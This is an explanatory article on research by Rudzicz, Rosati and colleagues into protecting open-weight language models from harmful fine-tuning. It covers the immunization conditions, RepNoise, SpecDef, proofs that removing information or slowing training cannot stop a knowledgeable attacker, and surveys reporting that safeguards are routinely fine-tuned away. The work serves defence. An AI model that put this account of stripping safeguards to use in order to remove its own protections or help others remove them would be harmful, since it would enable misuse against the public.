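The remaining safeguards are in the model's weights, which users can also change. Developers use fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but this removes little of what the model learned earlier. Anyone with the weights can therefore fine-tune the model again to restore harmful answers or teach it new harmful tasks. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The University of Waterloo's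 *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that an international team bypassed the protections of all 21 leading open-weight models it tested.

### The people and the earlier papers

Domenic Rosati, a doctoral student at Dalhousie since 2023, is first author of the group's main papers on this problem. Rosati and Rudzicz's website both list Rudzicz and Hassan Sajjad as his supervisors. Sajjad is an associate professor at Dalhousie whose group also works on the safety of open-weight models. He and Rudzicz are the last two authors on the papers, positions that usually go to senior researchers in computer science. Rudzicz is last on both safety papers from 2024 and on one of the three from 2026, and Sajjad is last on the other two.

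Rudzicz's group had already studied what language models store internally. As a model processes text, it forms numerical patterns called representations, and researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, on them. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs, for example, the representations must contain that information. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022), Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz used probes to predict how well a model would perform after fine-tuning.

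Rosati, Rudzicz, Sajjad and colleagues then worked on model editing, the attempt to change particular facts in a model without retraining it. Earlier tests had covered only the next few words after a prompt. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), the team examined longer passages and found that some methods made the intended change consistently but caused other facts to drift. A safety intervention can also damage parts of the model that it should leave alone.

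### Four conditions for a defence

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), Rosati, Wehner, Williams, Bartoszcze, Sajjad and Rudzicz set out what a defence should achieve. They worried that researchers might otherwise present defences that ruined the model or failed against examples the defender had not seen.

They treat the problem as one of cost. The attacker can afford to fine-tune a model but not to train one from scratch, and the defender tries to make harmful fine-tuning too expensive. The defender also decides what counts as harmful, chooses a way to score it, and sets the highest acceptable score, φ. A model is "immunized" if it meets these conditions:

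- Resistance: harmful fine-tuning should fail or take a long time. In the strong form, the score stays at or below φ after any number of training steps. In the weak form, it may eventually pass φ, but only after as many steps as the defender can force.
- Stability: the defended model should do about as well as the original on harmless tasks.
- Generalization: the defence should work against harmful examples that the defender did not have. These may come from the same domain as the defender's examples or, in a harder test, from a different one.
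- Trainability: people should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, in about the same number of steps as before.

Trainability is optional, because a model that nobody can retrain is still protected. But the authors expected people who wanted to fine-tune such a model for harmless purposes to try to break its defence.

The conditions are useful because a defence can easily meet one by failing another. Replacing a model's weights with random ones, for instance, would make it harmless but useless. The conditions do not settle what counts as harm, which the paper acknowledges is contentious, and they assume that the model behaves safely before anyone tampers with it.

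### RepNoise

Later that year, the group proposed RepNoise, a defence designed to meet all four. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) builds on evidence that safety training mostly leads a model to bypass its harmful representations without removing them. RepNoise is meant to remove the information in those representations before the model is released, since the developer has no control over it afterwards.

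Training adjusts a model's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The RepNoise loss has three parts:

L = ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

The first part, ℓ_stability, is the model's error in predicting harmless text. Keeping it low keeps the model useful. The second, ℓ_noise, measures how far the model's representations of harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it makes them more like noise. The third, ℓ_ascent, is the model's error in predicting harmful answers. Training increases this error because the term has a minus sign. The constants α and β weight the second and third parts.

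A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the representation from the layer before. The noise term is there because, without it, most of the change occurred in the last few layers. The earlier layers still held the information about harmful text, so fine-tuning could quickly make the model use it again.

The team tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model with about seven billion weights. A separate classifier scored how harmful its answers were, from 0 to 1. Before any attack, both the original and the defended model scored 0.05.

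| Condition | Measure | Original | RepNoise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance | Harmfulness after training on 10,000 harmful examples | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Stability | Score on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Generalization | Harmfulness after training on types of harm left out of the defence | 0.40 to 0.81 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Trainability | Word overlap with correct answers after harmless training, average of five tasks | 0.60 | 0.60 |

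The noise term provided most of the protection. With only the other two loss terms, harmfulness after the same attack was 0.70. Extra safety training, the most obvious remedy, gave no protection (0.76).

Two further experiments suggest that the defence worked across the model's layers, as intended. When the researchers kept the earliest layers fixed while applying RepNoise, the protection disappeared. They also trained probes to detect harmful questions from the model's representations. The probes were less accurate on a model defended with RepNoise than on the original, and a harmful fine-tuning attack did not restore their accuracy.

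A single dataset of questions and answers, BeaverTails, supplied the examples for both the defence and the attack, the training data for the classifier that scored the results, and the withheld types of harm in the generalization test. A real attacker would probably use different data, and RepNoise did badly when the data changed. The authors report that switching to HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions, could break the defence. A defence built on harmful questions also failed to protect against training the model to write toxic text. RepNoise therefore met the generalization condition only for withheld types of harm within the same dataset.

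The authors also acknowledge that stronger attacks could still defeat the defence, that its results depended heavily on its settings, and that it needs matched pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which are expensive to collect. Harmless fine-tuning may weaken it too. After training on one of the five harmless tasks, the defended model reached a harmfulness of 0.27 when attacked, compared with 0.08 for the same attack without that training.

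The May 2024 preprint was titled *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, a stronger claim than these results justify. The title of the version published at the NeurIPS conference describes RepNoise only as "a defence mechanism". In later tests, including the group's own, RepNoise and other existing defences proved weak.

### Slowing the training down

The group next aimed for a proof. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, published in February, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked what determines how many steps fine-tuning takes, and whether a developer could increase that number before releasing a model.

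Training usually works by gradient descent. At each step, the program works out which small changes to the weights would reduce the loss, and makes them. If the loss curves very sharply in one direction, a large step will overshoot and increase the loss, so the program has to take small steps. It then makes little progress in the other directions, so training takes more steps.

A model's curvature can change without any change in its output. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The output is the same whether a = 1 and b = 1 or a = 100 and b = 0.01, because the product is 1 in both cases. But raising b by 0.01 changes the product by 0.01 in the first case and by 1 in the second. In a larger model, training would need much smaller steps to avoid overshooting on a weight like b, so the other weights would barely move.

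The group's algorithm, SpecDef (Spectral Deformation), does this to selected layers of a real model. Each layer contains a matrix, a grid of weights that stretches its input by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef greatly increases the largest singular values and inserts an extra layer that cancels the effect. The model gives the same answers as before, but the loss curves more sharply. The group proves that increasing the singular values raises a lower bound on the curvature and hence slows training. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b took under 15 seconds.

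This almost automatically meets the stability condition, because the model's outputs stay the same. Trainability is a problem because the version in the February paper slows all training, including harmless training. A July follow-up, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, concerns control for particular kinds of data, which a developer would need to slow only harmful training.

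The February paper also proves that an attacker who knows enough about SpecDef can restore fast training, with work that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The same limit applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. This is a serious weakness in a security measure. Each bit added to a good cipher's key doubles the work of guessing it, but SpecDef gives the defender no comparable way to make an attack much harder with little effort.

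Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish between safety and security. Slower training could still prevent accidental misuse or help a developer show that it acted responsibly. But they conclude that stopping a determined and knowledgeable attacker will require methods other than controlling the speed of training.

### Why removing information is not enough

RepNoise was based on the idea that a model with less information about harmful text would be harder to retrain. Its central theorem, which used a simplified approximation of training, was that the weights hardest to retrain are those whose representations carry the least information about their inputs. In October 2026, the group showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues) that this idea does not hold in general. They proved that the amount of information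 in a model at release cannot, by itself, guarantee that harmful retraining will be slow.

They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing reveals nothing about another. Part of the argument follows from the example with a and b. Both versions of that model compute the same function, so their outputs contain the same information, but they train at different speeds. A guarantee based only on information must therefore give the same minimum number of steps for both, and that minimum can't exceed the number the faster version needs.

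That leaves open the possibility that with no information at all, every version would be slow. The paper rules this out with a very small example. The input X is either −1 or +1, and the task is to return X. The model's output is aX, and it starts with a = 0. It therefore always returns 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. The loss is

½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is now right every time. It had no information about the answer in its output, but it was a single step away from doing the task perfectly. The input already contained everything it needed, and training only had to connect it to the output.

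Real language models are far more complicated, but the example rules out a universal guarantee. It does not show that RepNoise's measured results were wrong. Rosati and colleagues say that removing information can still be useful, because it may also change the starting loss or the curvature in ways that slow an attack. But they no longer have a general reason to expect removal to slow attacks, so each defence needs either its own evidence or a proof about how training proceeds.

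In the same paper, Rosati and colleagues also question a different approach, filtering harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An earlier study, *Deep ignorance*, had found that filtered models were much harder to retrain for harm. Rosati's team rewrote that study's filtered and unfiltered models in different forms that gave the same answers. In their original forms, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions used to retrain it, and the unfiltered one reached 68.9%. In a rewritten form, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model in another way made it slower to retrain than the original filtered one.

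They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once the form of the model is taken into account. Their results are less clear on questions not used in the retraining, where the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0%, above the 45.3% of its original form but below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. With only three runs of each, it is hard to know whether the remaining gap is real. Still, the experiment shows that comparing two models in only one form each can be misleading.

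### Where the field stands

The survey by Casper and colleagues, which came out in March, describes filtering as one of the more successful ways to make open models resist harmful training. It relies partly on *Deep ignorance*, and Casper and O'Brien are the first two authors of both papers. Rudzicz co-authored the survey and later the October paper, which challenges this evidence.

The survey is much less positive about defences applied after the main training, such as RepNoise. Developers of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test them, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. Casper and colleagues doubt that resisting even thousands of steps would hinder an attacker much, since running them might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any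 model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make removing them not worth the effort.

The survey sets out 16 open problems, only some of which concern resistance to tampering. It also recommends that developers try to break their own safeguards before release, widen access in stages, and find better ways to trace modified copies. At the time of writing, its authors knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release.

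Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view from their own experiments in a second survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They sorted attacks and defences by whether they come before, during or after fine-tuning, and found that defences built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The defences' success also depended on the model. This resembles RepNoise's results on a new dataset.

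Other groups are still working on immunization. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026), Nguyen, Le and colleagues argue that earlier methods based on curvature need too much computation for large models. They propose a method that needs less computation and also looks for plateaus, flat regions of the loss. In their experiments, it resisted harmful fine-tuning while largely preserving the model's usefulness and its ability to learn harmless tasks. A plateau also works by slowing training, so an obvious next test is whether the limit that Rudzicz's group proved in February applies to this method too.

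### Rudzicz's own position and funding

Rudzicz shares the strongest claims in this work with his co-authors. In the two 2024 papers, he and his co-authors (five on the first, nine on the second) argue that a model is "fundamentally unsafe" if people can easily remove its safeguards, however well it behaves at release. The survey's views on releasing models in stages are those of 22 authors from universities, non-profits, companies and a government institute.

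On his website, Rudzicz describes his work on responsible AI as covering "model behaviour, interpretability, fairness, privacy, standards, and public accountability", without specifically mentioning open-weight models or harmful fine-tuning. His public comments on AI have mostly concerned health care, education and Atlantic Canada. Technical papers led by his student are not evidence of his personal position on whether companies should release their models' weights.

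His grants are better evidence of his commitment. The first was small. Dalhousie University lists it as US$5,750 from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In 2026 he won a US$257,710 research award from Amazon for a project called "Representation Immunization on Trainium: Scalable Noising & Weight-Locking". Trainium is Amazon's own chip for training AI models. Amazon Science's *34 Amazon Research Awards Build on Trainium recipients announced* lists Rudzicz as the recipient.

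The project's title combines RepNoise's noising idea with another approach. The 2024 paper on the four conditions suggested cryptographic methods that prevent unauthorised changes to a model's weights as a possible route to strong resistance. After the October result, noising needs an addition of this kind, or at least a new argument for why it should work.

Rudzicz also has a $345,000 Discovery grant for 2026 to 2031 from Canada's science and engineering research council, for "A Unified Framework for the Safety, Interpretability, and Ethical Deployment of LLMs" (large language models). His earlier Discovery grants, for speech production, health-care text and surgical safety, were all much smaller.
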